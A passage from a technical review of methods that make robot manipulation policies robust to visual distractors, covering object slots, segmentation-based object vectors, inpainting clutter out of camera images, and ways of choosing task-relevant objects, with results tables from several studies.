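Adding slots can reduce this error. Suppose the two-slot example had a third slot that matched the kettle with a logit of 3.0 and the other patches with logits of 0. The kettle's share in the cup slot would fall from 0.62 to 0.11, and the position in that slot would change from 21.7 cm to 13.3 cm, which removes most of the error but not all of it.

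To test this, Chapin and colleagues took DINOSAUR-Rob*, a model trained with ten slots, and ran it with 4 to 20 slots, training a separate policy for each slot count.

| Slots | Familiar scenes (%) | Scenes with distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | not stated in the text | 34 |
| 10 | 76 | 46 |
| 20 | about 61 | 60 |

With 20 slots, distractors made almost no difference, but success in familiar scenes was about 15 points lower than with 10. When there are more slots than objects, the extra slots divide objects into parts. The policy then has to find the cup among 20 vectors, some of which describe only a handle or a rim.

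The better number of slots depends on how often the robot will meet unfamiliar clutter. If a fraction c of its scenes contains distractors, the expected success rate is 76 − 30c percent with ten slots and about 61 − c percent with 20. The two rates are equal at c = 0.52, so 20 slots are better only if more than about half of the scenes are cluttered. Even then, the 20-slot policy's 60% success rate with distractors is slightly below Theia's 65%.

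The loss in familiar scenes may also have a simpler cause. The encoder never used more than ten slots during its own training, and one trained with 20 might split objects less often. Chapin and colleagues suggest two other solutions: combining fine and coarse slots, and letting the number of slots vary with the scene while a separate mechanism selects the relevant ones.

*SlotVLA* (2025) adds such a selection mechanism to a VLA. It uses slot attention with a task-dependent filter that keeps only the relevant object vectors. A second module then adds vectors that describe relations between objects, including the gripper and the background. This keeps the input small, but any object that the filter drops is unavailable to the policy.

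### Two earlier tests with mixed results

The 2025 study by Chapin and colleagues looks at first like independent support for these results. But its MetaWorld figures for Theia, R3M, VC-1, ResNet-50 and both DINOSAUR models are the same as those in the 2026 paper, so they count as one experiment. (The names changed, and "DINOSAUR*" in the earlier paper is the version trained on robot video.)

In the 2025 paper, DINOv2 gave the policy a single vector for the whole image, and the policy succeeded in 11% of rollouts with distractors. In the 2026 paper, it gave the policy one vector per patch, and the success rate was 39%. The COCO-trained DINOSAUR, at 21% in both, therefore had nearly twice DINOv2's success rate in the first paper and about half of it in the second. The earlier paper reports that the single vector always worked better, while the later one reports that patches consistently did,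 so it is hard to tell how much of any advantage comes from slots and how much from the way the baseline represents the image.

In separate physical experiments in 2025, Chapin and colleagues used the SO-100, a low-cost arm, on five household tasks with 30 demonstrations and ten rollouts each.

| Encoder | Familiar scenes (%) | Distractors (%) | Textures (%) | Lighting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
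| DINOv2, single vector | 22 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 8 | 22 | 32 |
| Theia | 32 | 32 | 28 | 22 |
| DINOSAUR, photographs | 40 | 18 | 32 | 30 |
| DINOSAUR, robot video | 44 | 28 | 34 | 36 |
| VideoSAUR, YouTube video | 60 | 26 | 44 | 50 |
| VideoSAUR, robot video | 72 | 24 | 50 | 58 |

VideoSAUR trained on robot video was by far the best encoder in familiar scenes and kept most of its success rate under new textures and lighting. With distractors, it lost two-thirds of its success rate, while Theia's did not fall. Using motion to form the slots seems to help the robot do the task, but there is no sign that it prevents slot merging. With 50 rollouts per condition, chance could explain all the differences between Theia and the slot models when distractors were present.

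Theia's result also shows that a single physical test is weak evidence for ranking encoders. With distractors, Theia was the best encoder on the SO-100, at 32%, but among the weaker ones on the Franka, at 6%. The two tests used different arms, tasks, policies and distractors.

Slots may also work poorly for small objects. In the MetaWorld task of placing a small puck on a shelf, DINOSAUR trained on photographs succeeded in 20% of rollouts and Theia in 55%. Chapin and colleagues think the puck was too small for DINOSAUR to separate from its surroundings. In the assembly task, which involves a larger object, DINOSAUR succeeded in 90% of rollouts and Theia in 36%.

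A smaller study has a result more favourable to slots. In *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025) tested SAVi, an earlier video model whose slots reconstruct pixels, in the ManiSkill simulator with 2,000 demonstrations per task. Reconstructing pixels was good enough here because the objects were plain coloured shapes. In the first task, the robot had to push a red cube to a target while other objects lay nearby.

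| Test scenes | R3M (%) | SAVi (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 88 | 69 |
| Distractors in new colours | 26 | 55 |
| New background colours | 70 | 60 |
| Distractors in new sizes | 76 | 56 |

When the distractors had new colours, R3M lost 70% of its success rate and SAVi lost only 20%. Each figure comes from 300 rollouts, so the difference is much larger than chance would explain. In the second task, picking up the cube and holding it at a set position, SAVi succeeded in 56% of familiar scenes and R3M in none, although R3M usually grasped the cube. Neither ever succeeded at the third task, placing the cube in a bin.

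The comparison somewhat favours SAVi. It had learnt to form slots on the same 2,000 demonstrations per task, which included this table, this robot and similar distractors, whereas R3M had learnt from video of people and stayed frozen. The distractors were also a milder challenge than in MetaWorld, because the demonstrations already contained distractors and only their colours were new, so SAVi did not have to assign slots to extra objects.

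These demonstrations come closer to the cardboard box problem than the other tests because the distractors were present during training. But their shapes, colours and positions were random, so they did not help predict the action. None of the slot studies includes a misleading object like the box, which a policy could still use to predict the action even if the box had its own vector.

### Object vectors from a segmentation model

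Segmentation models such as the Segment Anything Model (SAM), trained on very large collections of masks, can usually outline an unfamiliar object without further training, which avoids the need to discover objects from scratch. In *Composing Pre-Trained Object-Centric Representations for Robotics From "What" and "Where" Foundation Models*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2024) compared SAM with an unsupervised segmenter that they trained on images from their own demonstrations. For two tasks with distractors, SAM scored 0.99 out of 1 on the adjusted Rand index for foreground objects, while the unsupervised method scored 0.2 and 0.1.

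Their method, POCR, builds the vectors in four steps:

1. SAM proposes masks for a reference image, usually the first frame of a demonstration. A simple rule discards the background and any masks that overlap with larger ones.
2. In each new image, POCR matches the masks to those in the reference image by comparing their DINOv2 features, so that the cup always has the same place in the list.
3. It blacks out everything outside each mask and passes the result through a pretrained encoder. The best choice was LIV, which had learnt from video of people.
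4. It attaches the coordinates of the box that encloses the mask.

Each object has a vector for what it is and four numbers for where it is. A mask either includes a pixel or excludes it, so a kettle cannot be 62% part of the cup, as it can with slots, unless SAM draws the mask wrongly.

Shi and colleagues tested POCR in simulation with 100 demonstrations per task and three training runs. In the cup task, the robot had to pick up a red cup placed near a cup of another colour. POCR succeeded in 79.3% of rollouts, compared with 49.3% for LIV applied to the whole image. Adding a carrot and a banana, neither of which appeared in the demonstrations, lowered POCR's success rate to 76.0% and LIV's to 27.0%. These figures use the best checkpoint from each training run, which makes both methods look somewhat better than they would in practice.

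In ten trials per condition on a physical arm, POCR put an apple in a pot 70% of the time and LIV 40%. Adding a pear lowered success to 60% for POCR and 20% for LIV, while a blue cloth under the objects lowered it to 50% for POCR and zero for LIV. Separate vectors did not help with closing a laptop, a task with a single object, where POCR succeeded in 32.7% of rollouts and LIV in 35.3%.

The small drop with the carrot and banana may be due more to the matching than to the vectors. The reference image contains only the objects from the demonstrations, and POCR searches the new scene for matches to them. A carrot has no counterpart in the reference image, so the policy may never receive a vector for it. The matching would not filter out a cardboard box that appeared in every demonstration, because the box would be in the reference image too.

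### Was the SAM baseline a fair comparison?

*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* also tested object vectors from SAM, with DINOv2 as the encoder, and reached the opposite conclusion. The policies failed to learn the tasks even in familiar scenes, so Chapin and colleagues did not test them with distractors. Their reasons are that the vectors contained no coordinates, the masks were unstable from frame to frame, and the system was too slow for a robot that has to react quickly.

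The paper deliberately left coordinates out of the baseline and gave it only appearance features to make the comparison fair, since the slot models received no explicit coordinates either. But slots carry position information anyway. A ViT adds it to every patch, slot attention averages it into the slots, and the paper itself describes slots as capturing both appearance and location. The restriction therefore removed position information only from the baseline.

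Shi and colleagues had already found that POCR performed significantly worse without the positions, and their results for the cup task show by how much.

| Input to the policy | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| LIV on the whole image | 49.3 |
| Boxes around the objects, no appearance | 55.7 |
| Boxes, plus an encoder trained from scratch | 32.7 |
| Boxes, plus LIV on each object | 79.3 |

Object coordinates alone gave better results than LIV on the complete image. A policy can hardly pick up a cup if its input describes the cup's appearance but not its location. The SAM baseline's failure is therefore weak evidence against object vectors from segmentation models. A fair test would add each object's coordinates to its vector and use the same distractor scenes as the slot models' test.

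The other two objections are stronger. Shi and colleagues concede that SAM makes POCR slow. They found that objects were matched almost perfectly between frames, but their policy predicts only a few key poses per task, so a mask that flickers between those poses does no harm. The policies in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* need a good mask at every step.

GROOT, the method in *Learning Generalizable Manipulation Policies with Object-Centric 3D Representations* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), runs at 20 actions per second, which shows that neither problem rules out fast control. It starts from one annotated frame and uses a tracking model to follow the masks through the video instead of segmenting every frame anew. It then uses depth camera readings to turn each mask into a cloud of points measured from the robot's base. The points therefore include the object's position, which stays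 the same if someone moves the camera.

GROOT also differs from POCR and from slots in how it chooses the objects. After recording the demonstrations, a person scribbles on the task-relevant objects in a single image, and the policy receives only those objects. The scribbles add information that the demonstrations lack about which objects matter to the task. If the person marks the cup but not the cardboard box, the policy cannot learn to follow the box, however well the box predicts the action.

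At test time, the policy depends on finding the marked objects again. If the new scene contains a different mug, GROOT uses SAM to outline every object and selects the one whose DINOv2 features are most similar to those of the mug in the annotated image. This lets a policy trained on one mug pick up others. But the rule always selects the closest match, so if there are two mugs on the table, it selects the one that looks more like the training mug, and if there are none, it selects some other object.

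## Removing distractors from the camera image

A policy can also keep its ordinary camera input while another program paints the distractors out of each image. This needs no object vectors and, in its simplest form, no retraining, so an engineer can add it to an existing VLA. But it needs a relevance set, the objects a method treats as relevant to the task. Most of the methods below get this set from the instruction, some with the help of a vision-language model (VLM), a network that answers questions about images. The discussion assumes for now that the set is correct.

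### From the instruction to an edited image

Song and colleagues call their method Concept-Gated Visual Distillation (CGVD). For the instruction "put spoon on towel", it has five steps:

1. **Segment.** A fixed rule extracts "spoon" and "towel" from the instruction. A second list names kinds of object that may appear as clutter, such as spatulas, forks and knives. SAM3, a version of the Segment Anything Model that accepts text, outlines everything in the first camera frame that matches either list.
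2. **Protect.** CGVD checks which of the outlined regions is really the spoon, and marks the spoon, the towel and the robot as things that must stay visible.
3. **Subtract.** It removes the protected area from the distractor mask.
4. **Fill.** LaMa, a network for inpainting (filling a removed image region with generated background), paints over what remains of the mask. It also paints over the robot, which leaves a picture of the table without distractors or arm.
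5. **Composite.** In every later frame, CGVD pastes this stored background over the distractors and then copies the robot's current pixels on top.

The formula for the third step is

M_inp = dilate(M_dist, r_d) \ dilate(M_safe, r_s)

where M_dist marks the distractors, M_safe marks the spoon and towel, dilate(M, r) enlarges a mask by r pixels on every side, and the backslash removes the second mask from the first. The radius r_s is at least as large as r_d, which gives the protected objects a buffer. Suppose a fork lies three pixels from the spoon and r_s is eight. A strip of the fork up to about five pixels wide then stays in the image, but the spoon stays whole.

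The last step blends the stored background c with the live frame oₜ:

ôₜ = α ⊙ c + (1 − α) ⊙ oₜ

Here α is a blurred copy of the mask, so the pasted areas have soft edges. The robot's pixels go on top because the arm often passes over these areas and must stay visible to the policy.

### When a spatula passes for a spoon

SAM3 handles each text prompt separately, so the prompt "spoon" may also return a spatula. CGVD therefore compares how confidently SAM3 matched a region s to the target with how confidently it matched the same region to anything on the clutter list:

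g(s) = σ_safe(s) − max σ_dist(d)

The maximum is taken over the distractor regions d that overlap sufficiently with s. CGVD then scores each candidate as (1 + g) × σ_safe and protects only the highest-scoring one.

In the paper's example, SAM3 matches a spatula to "spoon" with confidence 0.6 and to "spatula" with confidence 0.9. This gives g = 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 and a score of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Suppose the real spoon is partly hidden and matches "spoon" with only 0.5 and "spatula" with 0.2. Its g is 0.3 and its score is 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, so CGVD protects the spoon, whereas confidence in "spoon" alone would have favoured the spatula.

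This correction works only if the clutter list includes spatulas. If it did not, and the region matched nothing else on the list, nothing would be subtracted, and the spatula would outscore the real spoon with 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. The real spoon would then be unprotected, and CGVD would paint it out if SAM3 also mistook it for a fork.

Any object missing from the clutter list also stays in the image. *Augmented Reality for RObots (ARRO)* (2025) avoids this by listing only what to keep, the gripper and the objects it manipulates, and masking out everything else. However, if someone forgets to list an object the robot needs, that object disappears from the image.

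### What a plain fill does to the policy

Song and colleagues tested CGVD with π0 in a simulator, placing 18 lookalike distractors on the table. They ran 200 rollouts for each version of the method.

| Version | Spoon placed on towel (%) |
|---|---|
| Unedited image | 43.0 |
| Full CGVD | 77.5 |
| Without protection of the robot's pixels | 73.0 |
| Without the check on the target | 65.0 |
| Average colour instead of inpainting | 56.5 |

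The improvement from 43.0% to 77.5% is far too large to be due to chance. Leaving out the check on the target lowered the score by 12.5 points, because CGVD sometimes painted over the real spoon. Leaving out robot protection lowered it by 4.5 points, which could be noise.

The plain-fill version hid the distractors as completely as the full method, but its success rate was 21 points lower. Hiding the distractors is therefore not enough, because flat patches with hard edges are themselves a distribution shift for π0, which learnt from ordinary camera images. Song and colleagues compare these patches to adversarial patches, image regions designed to mislead a network. The plain fill still did better than the unedited image by 13.5 points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 23), so the patches were less harmful than 18 lookalikes.

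CGVD also helped when the distractors were other spoons. When π0 was instructed to move the spoon with the green handle and there were four distractor spoons, CGVD raised its success rate from 57% to 73%. With only one distractor spoon, the success rate was slightly lower with CGVD than on the unedited image (69% against 74%), but this difference could be due to chance.

These tests took place entirely in simulation, which helped the method somewhat because the simulator supplied an exact outline of the robot. A physical system would have to get that outline from SAM3.

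### The carrot that was easier to find in clutter

The second task, putting a carrot on a plate, used the same arm, policies and kinds of distractor. On this task, CGVD did worse than leaving the clutter in the image. Song and colleagues describe the drop in performance as consistent in one passage and slight in another.

They offer two explanations. The first is that the clutter was useful, because a moderately full table resembled the pretraining scenes and may have given the models landmarks. The second is that the inpainting left artefacts that distorted the geometry of the scene.

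The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because CGVD removes the objects and adds the artefacts in the same step. Equal success rates on an inpainted table and a truly empty one, with the carrot and plate in the same places, would suggest that the artefacts do little harm. Song and colleagues also tested tables with no distractors, but they do not use this comparison to explain the result. Another test would be to inpaint a few patches of bare table in an empty scene, which adds artefacts without removing anything. A third possible explanation is that CGVD sometimes erased part of the carrot or the plate. Song and colleagues tested the separate components only on the spoon task, so their results do not rule this out either.

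Some of the loss may need no special explanation. Let e be the success rate on an empty table, c the rate with clutter and m the loss that the editing itself causes. Removing the clutter gives a success rate of about e − m, so it helps only when

e − c > m

For the carrot, the policies succeeded slightly more often with moderate clutter than with none, so e − c was negative and even a flawless edit would have lowered the success rate. This doesn't apply to the most cluttered tables, where the success rate fell again.

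It is also unclear how far the result extends. Song and colleagues attribute it partly to the task and partly to clutter that does not resemble the target. Neither explanation has much support, since the evidence is one task that benefited and one that did not. An engineer can't assume that removing distractors will help a new task and would need to measure c with and without them.

One way to limit the damage is to remove only the objects that cause failures. BYOVLA does this by first testing how sensitive the policy is to each object. *StageCraft* (2026) gives a VLM a few past rollouts that include the expected distractors and asks whether any of those distractors should be removed. The system then physically moves those objects out of the way before the task begins, which leaves no artefacts in the image.

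### Masking at test time only, or in training as well

CGVD edits the camera images of a policy that was trained on unedited ones. This works for clutter that is new to the policy, but the policy can fail badly if it has learnt to rely on the object being removed. In Park and colleagues' Pong experiment, the policy trained with the score visible lost heavily once the score was masked, while the one trained with it masked played well either way. A policy that finds the cup by looking for the cardboard box would lose its cue if CGVD erased the box. To prevent causal confusion, the mask has to cover the box in the training demonstrations.

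Masking in training also changes what works best as a replacement for the masked pixels. In *ALOHA Lightning*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded demonstrations by having a person hold and move a two-armed robot's grippers. The person's hands were therefore in every training image but would be absent when the robot worked alone. The team covered the region around each hand with a black rectangle, positioned using the robot's joint angles, and drew the same rectangles when the robot was running. They compared this with no masking and with using a generative model to paint the hands out.

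| Task | No mask (%) | Inpainting (%) | Black mask in training and use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstacking cups | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Inserting a battery | 75 | 65 | 85 |
| Clearing a table | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Folding shorts | 90 | 80 | 100 |

The black rectangles did at least as well as inpainting on every task, the opposite of the CGVD result. This policy was trained on images with the rectangles, so they were familiar, whereas the inpainting left artefacts. The success rates are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 rollouts per task, too few for any single difference in the table to be conclusive.

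In a related check, *Shadow* (2025) replaced the robot's own pixels with a plain silhouette in both training and evaluation. Success did not change significantly on any task, in simulation or on a physical robot. The silhouette still shows where the arm is, so this result applies to removing the arm's appearance, not its position.

OBEYED-VLA, by Vo and colleagues, applies the same principle to a VLA. A segmentation network outlines every object in the images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, and the program writes a number on each object. At the start of the rollout, the VLM Qwen3-VL picks the numbers of the objects mentioned in the instruction from the fixed camera's image. In the wrist camera's image, where objects appear from odd angles, it looks for the region that matches a crop of the object from the fixed camera.

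Everything else in both images becomes black. Another network estimates depth, and the policy receives a depth map of the selected objects instead of their colours. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on their single-object demonstrations with the images processed this way.

On a physical arm, the resulting policy succeeded in 93.8% of rollouts with no distractors, 92.7% with one, 85.0% with four and 79.2% with seven. The success rate of policies fine-tuned on the original camera images had fallen below 10% as the number of distractors rose. The next table shows what each part of the method contributes. In the second column, the instruction identified the target only by its position in a row of three objects. In the third, the demonstrations included neither the target nor any of the four distractors.

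| Input to π0 | Four distractors (%) | Target named by position (%) | Unfamiliar objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 5 | 20 | 11 |
| Masked colour, cameras handled separately | 71 | 37 | 57 |
| Masked colour, cameras matched | 83 | 70 | 70 |
| Masked depth, cameras handled separately | 69 | 43 | 69 |
| Masked depth, cameras matched | 85 | 73 | 78 |

Most of the gain comes from hiding the other objects. Replacing colour with depth hardly matters for familiar objects but adds 8 to 12 points for unfamiliar ones, which suggests the policy had relied partly on surface appearance. Matching the cameras matters most for instructions such as "the left object", because the VLM often picks the wrong region when its only input is the wrist image.

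The policy itself may still just pick up whatever is visible, as its demonstrations allowed. This rule also works in clutter because the VLM selects the requested object and the mask leaves only that object visible. When the requested object was missing, the masked view contained nothing to pick up, so the method correctly refrained from grasping in about 95% of rollouts, compared with at most about 40% for π0.5 on the original images.

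Vo and colleagues did not test the masks on a policy trained without them, so the results do not show how much of the gain depends on retraining. The baselines were also trained without cluttered demonstrations. Masking clearly beats training on single objects alone, but the study does not show whether it beats training on cluttered scenes.

### Removal guided by a vision-language model

*LENS* also uses a VLM to select the relevant objects, but leaves the policy unchanged, as CGVD does. GPT-4o receives the goal and an overhead image with a box around each object, and returns a list of the objects to keep. An inpainting network erases the rest, and π0.5 receives the result.

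The simulated tests used the scenes with extra copies of the target bowl, where clutter had lowered success from 85% to 50%. *LENS* raised success to 69%, recovering a little over half of the loss. The simulator provided exact object outlines, so poor segmentation cannot explain the remaining 16-point gap. It could come from GPT-4o's choices or from the policy's reaction to inpainted images. In one published example, the VLM kept a distractor because the prompt was ambiguous.

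On a physical arm, π0.5 had to put a named plush fruit in a bowl, with ten rollouts per fruit and condition.

| Fruit | Cluttered image (successes) | After removal (successes) |
|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Pear | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Banana | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Apple | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In total, successes rose from 2 to 18 out of 40, a clear improvement, although each row covers few trials. This test used detected outlines instead of exact ones, so the method does not depend on a simulator's masks. The table has no uncluttered condition, so it does not show how many of the remaining 22 failures were due to clutter rather than the difficulty of the task itself.

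*PEEK* (2025) uses a VLM to predict a mask of where the policy should attend and a path for the motion, and draws both on the policy's input image. The paper reports large improvements on physical robots, but notes that the VLM's errors carry over to the policy and are more likely in unfamiliar scenes.

### Masking the training loss instead of the image

A mask can also change what a network has to predict while leaving its input intact. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) does this in latent action models, which learn from video without recorded actions. One network summarizes the change between two frames in a vector z, the latent action. A second network predicts the second frame from the first frame and z. If only the robot moves, z has to describe just the robot's action, but if a video is playing in the background, z also has to describe the video because that reduces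 the prediction error.

Fechner and colleagues therefore count the error only on the pixels of the robot or other controlled body:

L = ‖M ⊙ (ô − o)‖² / ‖M‖₁

where o is the real next frame, ô is the prediction, M is 1 on the robot's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ‖M‖₁ is the number of pixels in the mask. For example, if the prediction is wrong by 0.1 on each of 50 robot pixels and by 0.5 on each of 950 background pixels, the full squared error is 0.5 + 237.5 = 238. The background supplies nearly all of it, so training concentrates on the background. With the mask, only the 0.5 remains.

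A policy then learns to predict z from the full image, and a small network trained on some recorded actions converts z into commands. The final policy runs without segmentation.

The tests used simulated bodies and robot arms in front of moving videos, and some tasks also had camera shake and changing colours. The results are percentages of the expert's return or success rate.

| Training method | Control tasks (%) | Robot arm tasks (%) |
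|---|---|---|
| Loss on the whole image | 7.6 | 63.6 |
| Loss on the robot, exact masks | 37.8 | 84.3 |
| Loss on the robot, masks from SAM 2.1 | 35.8 | 83.2 |
| Related method with action labels from the start | 56.6 | 78.1 |

The masked version differed from the first row in ways besides the loss, such as receiving the mask as an extra input. But removing only the masked loss more than doubled the error in recovering the true actions, so the loss accounts for much of the improvement. Masks from SAM 2.1 worked almost as well as exact ones. When Fechner and colleagues shrank or enlarged the exact masks until their Jaccard index with the originals fell to about 0.4, the method still recovered actions better than the other methods that used no action labels.

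Fechner and colleagues also tried blacking out everything except the robot in the input, and the accuracy of the recovered actions was statistically indistinguishable from that with a masked loss. They still prefer masking the loss, because the network can then see things outside the mask that affect the action, such as a cup near the gripper. This is a sensible reason, but the benchmarks do not confirm it. Their suggested explanation is that the bodies in these tasks move mostly under their own power, so seeing the surroundings helps little.

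This method helps less with the cardboard box problem than its results suggest, because the mask marks the robot but not the object it should reach for. The policy still learns from complete images by ordinary cloning, except that it predicts z instead of a recorded action. If the box always stands beside the cup, the policy can use the box to predict z. The method also applies only to networks that predict images, since the usual cloning loss measures error in the action and has no pixels to mask.

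### Missed objects, delays and outdated backgrounds

Masking the target by mistake is much worse than missing a distractor, because the task becomes nearly impossible when the target is hidden, while the policy may tolerate one more object in view. Both errors become more likely in dense clutter. If the segmentation model found each of 18 distractors with a probability of 95%, and the errors were independent, it would find all of them in only 40% of scenes.

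OBEYED-VLA mostly fails in other ways. When a mayonnaise bottle partly hid a mustard bottle, the segmentation network merged the two, and the policy received both as the target. The wrist camera's mask was still correct, but the policy had no way to give that view more weight. Masks were reliable on the single-object demonstrations, so the policy had never trained on such errors. Vo and colleagues report that failed grasps of a correctly selected object were more common.

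Masks that are recomputed during the rollout can also flicker. A mask that fails independently in 1% of frames will fail at least once in 63% of 100-frame rollouts, and an object that briefly appears or vanishes may disturb the robot's motion. Tracking the masks from frame to frame reduces the flicker. *TAG* (2026) runs the policy on both the original image and a copy with objects erased, then uses the difference between the two predictions to strengthen the objects' influence on the action. Because the policy still receives the original image, a bad mask cannot hide the target completely.

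These methods add computation time. CGVD needs 4.9 seconds before the first action and then 421 milliseconds per step, compared with 317 for π0 alone. A query to GPT-4o in *LENS* takes about 1.8 seconds. In OBEYED-VLA, one cycle takes 0.78 seconds, of which π0 takes 0.15. The average rollout took 34.3 seconds instead of 26.5. Vo and colleagues reduced this to 29.8 seconds by estimating depth in parallel and calling the VLM only when a new object appeared or a selected one disappeared.

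Using new images less often lowered OBEYED-VLA's success rate. The policy normally carries out ten actions, or one second of motion, before it uses a new image. With four distractors, it succeeded in 85% of rollouts at this setting, 76% with 15 actions, and 56% with 20.

CGVD stays fairly fast because it computes the clean background only once per episode. If the arm knocks a fork out of its original position, the fork reappears in the image because the mask doesn't move with it. More seriously, the stored picture of an empty table hides anything that later enters a painted area, such as a person's hand. Even the spoon may disappear while the gripper carries it across such an area, because the last step, as the paper describes it, restores only the robot's pixels. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a static background, and say that updating the masks continuously would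 currently be too slow.

Newer masks do not fully solve this. OBEYED-VLA calls the VLM again when a new object appears, but a hand is not part of the instruction, so it would stay black. An object painted out of the image is still on the table, where the arm can hit it. In Rasouli and colleagues' tests, π0 often hit distractors even when they were visible. When *LENS* simplifies a scene for a conventional motion planner, the collision checks still include the removed objects. A VLA that acts on the edited image has no such check, so the robot needs a separate one based on the unedited camera view.

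## Deciding which objects are relevant

Hiding distractors, protecting the target from random dropping, and giving the policy only certain object vectors all require a set of relevant objects. This set can come from a person, the demonstrator's gaze, the instruction, a VLM, the trained policy, or trial and error. Some of these sources take almost no effort to use, but a source can help against causal confusion only if it contains information that the demonstrations lack.

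### Why the demonstrations cannot settle the question

In the cardboard box example, the positions of the cup and the box, each measured from its average, are equal in every demonstration, so swapping the two columns of numbers leaves the dataset unchanged. Any rule that computes relevance from these positions and the recorded actions must therefore give both objects the same score. A rule that uses real images could score them differently, because the cup and the box differ in size and colour, but those differences do not show which one the demonstrator was reaching for.

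Attention learned from demonstrations has this limitation. In VIOLA, Zhu and colleagues use a pretrained detector to propose the image regions most likely to contain objects. A transformer receives a vector for each region and an action token, an extra vector that gathers information from the others and is used to predict the action. Only the cloning loss trains the attention weights, so nobody has to label the relevant objects.

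Learning relevance through the cloning loss works fairly well for some unfamiliar clutter. Adding distractors lowered VIOLA's success rate from 87.6% to 74.4% in the sorting task and from 84.2% to 73.2% in the kitchen task, though the drop was larger in the stacking task, from 71.3% to 38.6%. But if a box in the demonstrations helps predict the action, the cloning loss rewards attention to the box as well, so the learned relevance inherits the correlations it was supposed to correct.

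### What a sensitivity probe measures

A trained policy can also reveal which objects it uses. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, present BYOVLA, which applies such a test to an existing VLA without retraining it. GPT-4o first lists the irrelevant objects in the opening image, and a segmentation model outlines them. BYOVLA then blurs one object at a time and compares the predicted movements:

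Δ(r) = (1/KT) Σₖ Σₜ ‖pₖₜ − p̃ₖₜ‖

Here pₖₜ is the hand's predicted displacement at step t of sample k, p̃ₖₜ is the same quantity after blurring region r, K is the number of samples and T is the number of steps in each. If Δ is at least 2 mm, an inpainting network removes the object. For backgrounds, BYOVLA adds noise instead of blur and recolours the region until the policy's sensitivity falls below a threshold of 1 mm.

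In physical tests in a toy kitchen, adding five distractors lowered the rate at which Octo, a small VLA, succeeded in putting a carrot on a plate from 67% to 27%. BYOVLA restored the original rate, but removing everything on GPT-4o's list did not. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training scenes contained distractors, so an emptied and heavily inpainted kitchen resembled them less. Replacing BYOVLA's probe with GradCAM, which combines attention weights with gradients, also failed to restore the rate.

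The probe showed no advantage in the other task, where OpenVLA had to put an eggplant in a pot. Distractors lowered its success rate from 100% to 60%, and BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 points of that loss with or without the probe. Most of these comparisons used only 15 trials per method, and the carrot test with distractors used 30.

Octo's actions also contain random variation, which the formula does not subtract. If each coordinate of a predicted movement has a standard deviation of 1 mm, two independent samples for the same image are 2.3 mm apart on average, which is above the threshold. Averaging the distances over more samples does not help, because distances are never negative and so cannot cancel out. The threshold therefore has to be larger than the distance that random variation alone produces.

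A more basic problem is that a probe measures which objects the policy uses, and these may differ from the ones it should use. In the linear policy where the cup and the box each have half of the influence, moving either object by the same distance changes the action equally. If the box has 80% of the influence, the probe ranks it above the cup. BYOVLA therefore needs GPT-4o's list of supposedly irrelevant objects, and uses the probe only to decide which of them to remove.

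If a policy had learnt to follow the box, BYOVLA would erase that cue even with a correct list. A high sensitivity reading is more useful as a diagnosis, because a task-irrelevant object that has a large effect on the action is a good reason to retrain the policy.

### Marking the objects by hand

A person who knows the task can mark the relevant objects directly, as with GROOT's scribbles, which take only a few mouse clicks. Marking what to keep excludes every other cue, including ones nobody has noticed, so the person doesn't have to suspect that the box is a distractor.

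Zhu and colleagues compared GROOT with VIOLA on three simulated tasks. The table shows success rates in the original scenes and after severe background changes, averaged over three training runs with 20 episodes each.

| Task | VIOLA, original (%) | VIOLA, new background (%) | GROOT, original (%) | GROOT, new background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moka pot on stove | 61.7 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 63.3 |
| Frying pan on stove | 90.0 | 6.7 | 65.0 | 58.3 |
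| Moving a mug | 85.0 | 48.3 | 73.3 | 83.3 |

VIOLA did better in two of the original scenes, but GROOT was far more reliable with a new background. Zhu and colleagues attribute GROOT's reliability to its direct attention to task-relevant objects. That probably explains part of the difference, but GROOT also replaces colour with three-dimensional points, and VIOLA receives a summary of the whole image, including the background. The experiment does not separate the effect of the scribbles from the effects of these other design differences.

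People who mark the relevant objects by hand err mainly by leaving some out. The GROOT paper treats as background everything except the task's foreground objects, so an obstacle disappears from the input unless the person marks it. The person also marks objects for each task before knowing what will be on the table when the robot runs.

### Recording where the demonstrator looks

People tend to look at what they are acting on, so recording a demonstrator's gaze during the task can provide information about which objects are relevant. GABRIL (Banayeeanzade et al.) uses this information only during training, so the finished policy needs no eye tracker.

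The method first turns the gaze points around frame i into a mask:

gᵢ ∝ Σⱼ α^|j| N((xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ), (γ/β^|j|)² I)

Each term is a round spot centred on the point where the person looked j frames earlier or later. With α and β below 1, spots from more distant frames are fainter and wider. The mask includes future frames because people often look at an object shortly before it matters. The mask is then rescaled to values between 0 and 1.

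GABRIL adds a second term to the cloning loss:

L = L_cloning + λ × mean (φ(f(o)) − g)²

where f is the visual encoder. The function φ averages the absolute values of the encoder's features at each position, applies a softmax and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Training therefore favours strong features where the person looked and weak ones elsewhere.

The theoretical argument assumes that irrelevant objects never affect gaze. If the encoder's features could also be recovered exactly from the gaze map, the action would depend on the gaze map alone, and a change that didn't alter the person's gaze could not affect the action. But a gaze map shows only where to look, and a policy also needs to know what is there. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore use a φ that discards information, so the guarantee no longer holds. They also concede that experts sometimes look at distractors.

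The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of human play on 15 Atari games and trained eight policies per game and method. The table shows the average improvement in score over ordinary behavioral cloning. GMD, an earlier method, uses gaze to set the probability of dropping each part of the feature map.

| Method | Original games (%) | Previous action printed on screen (%) |
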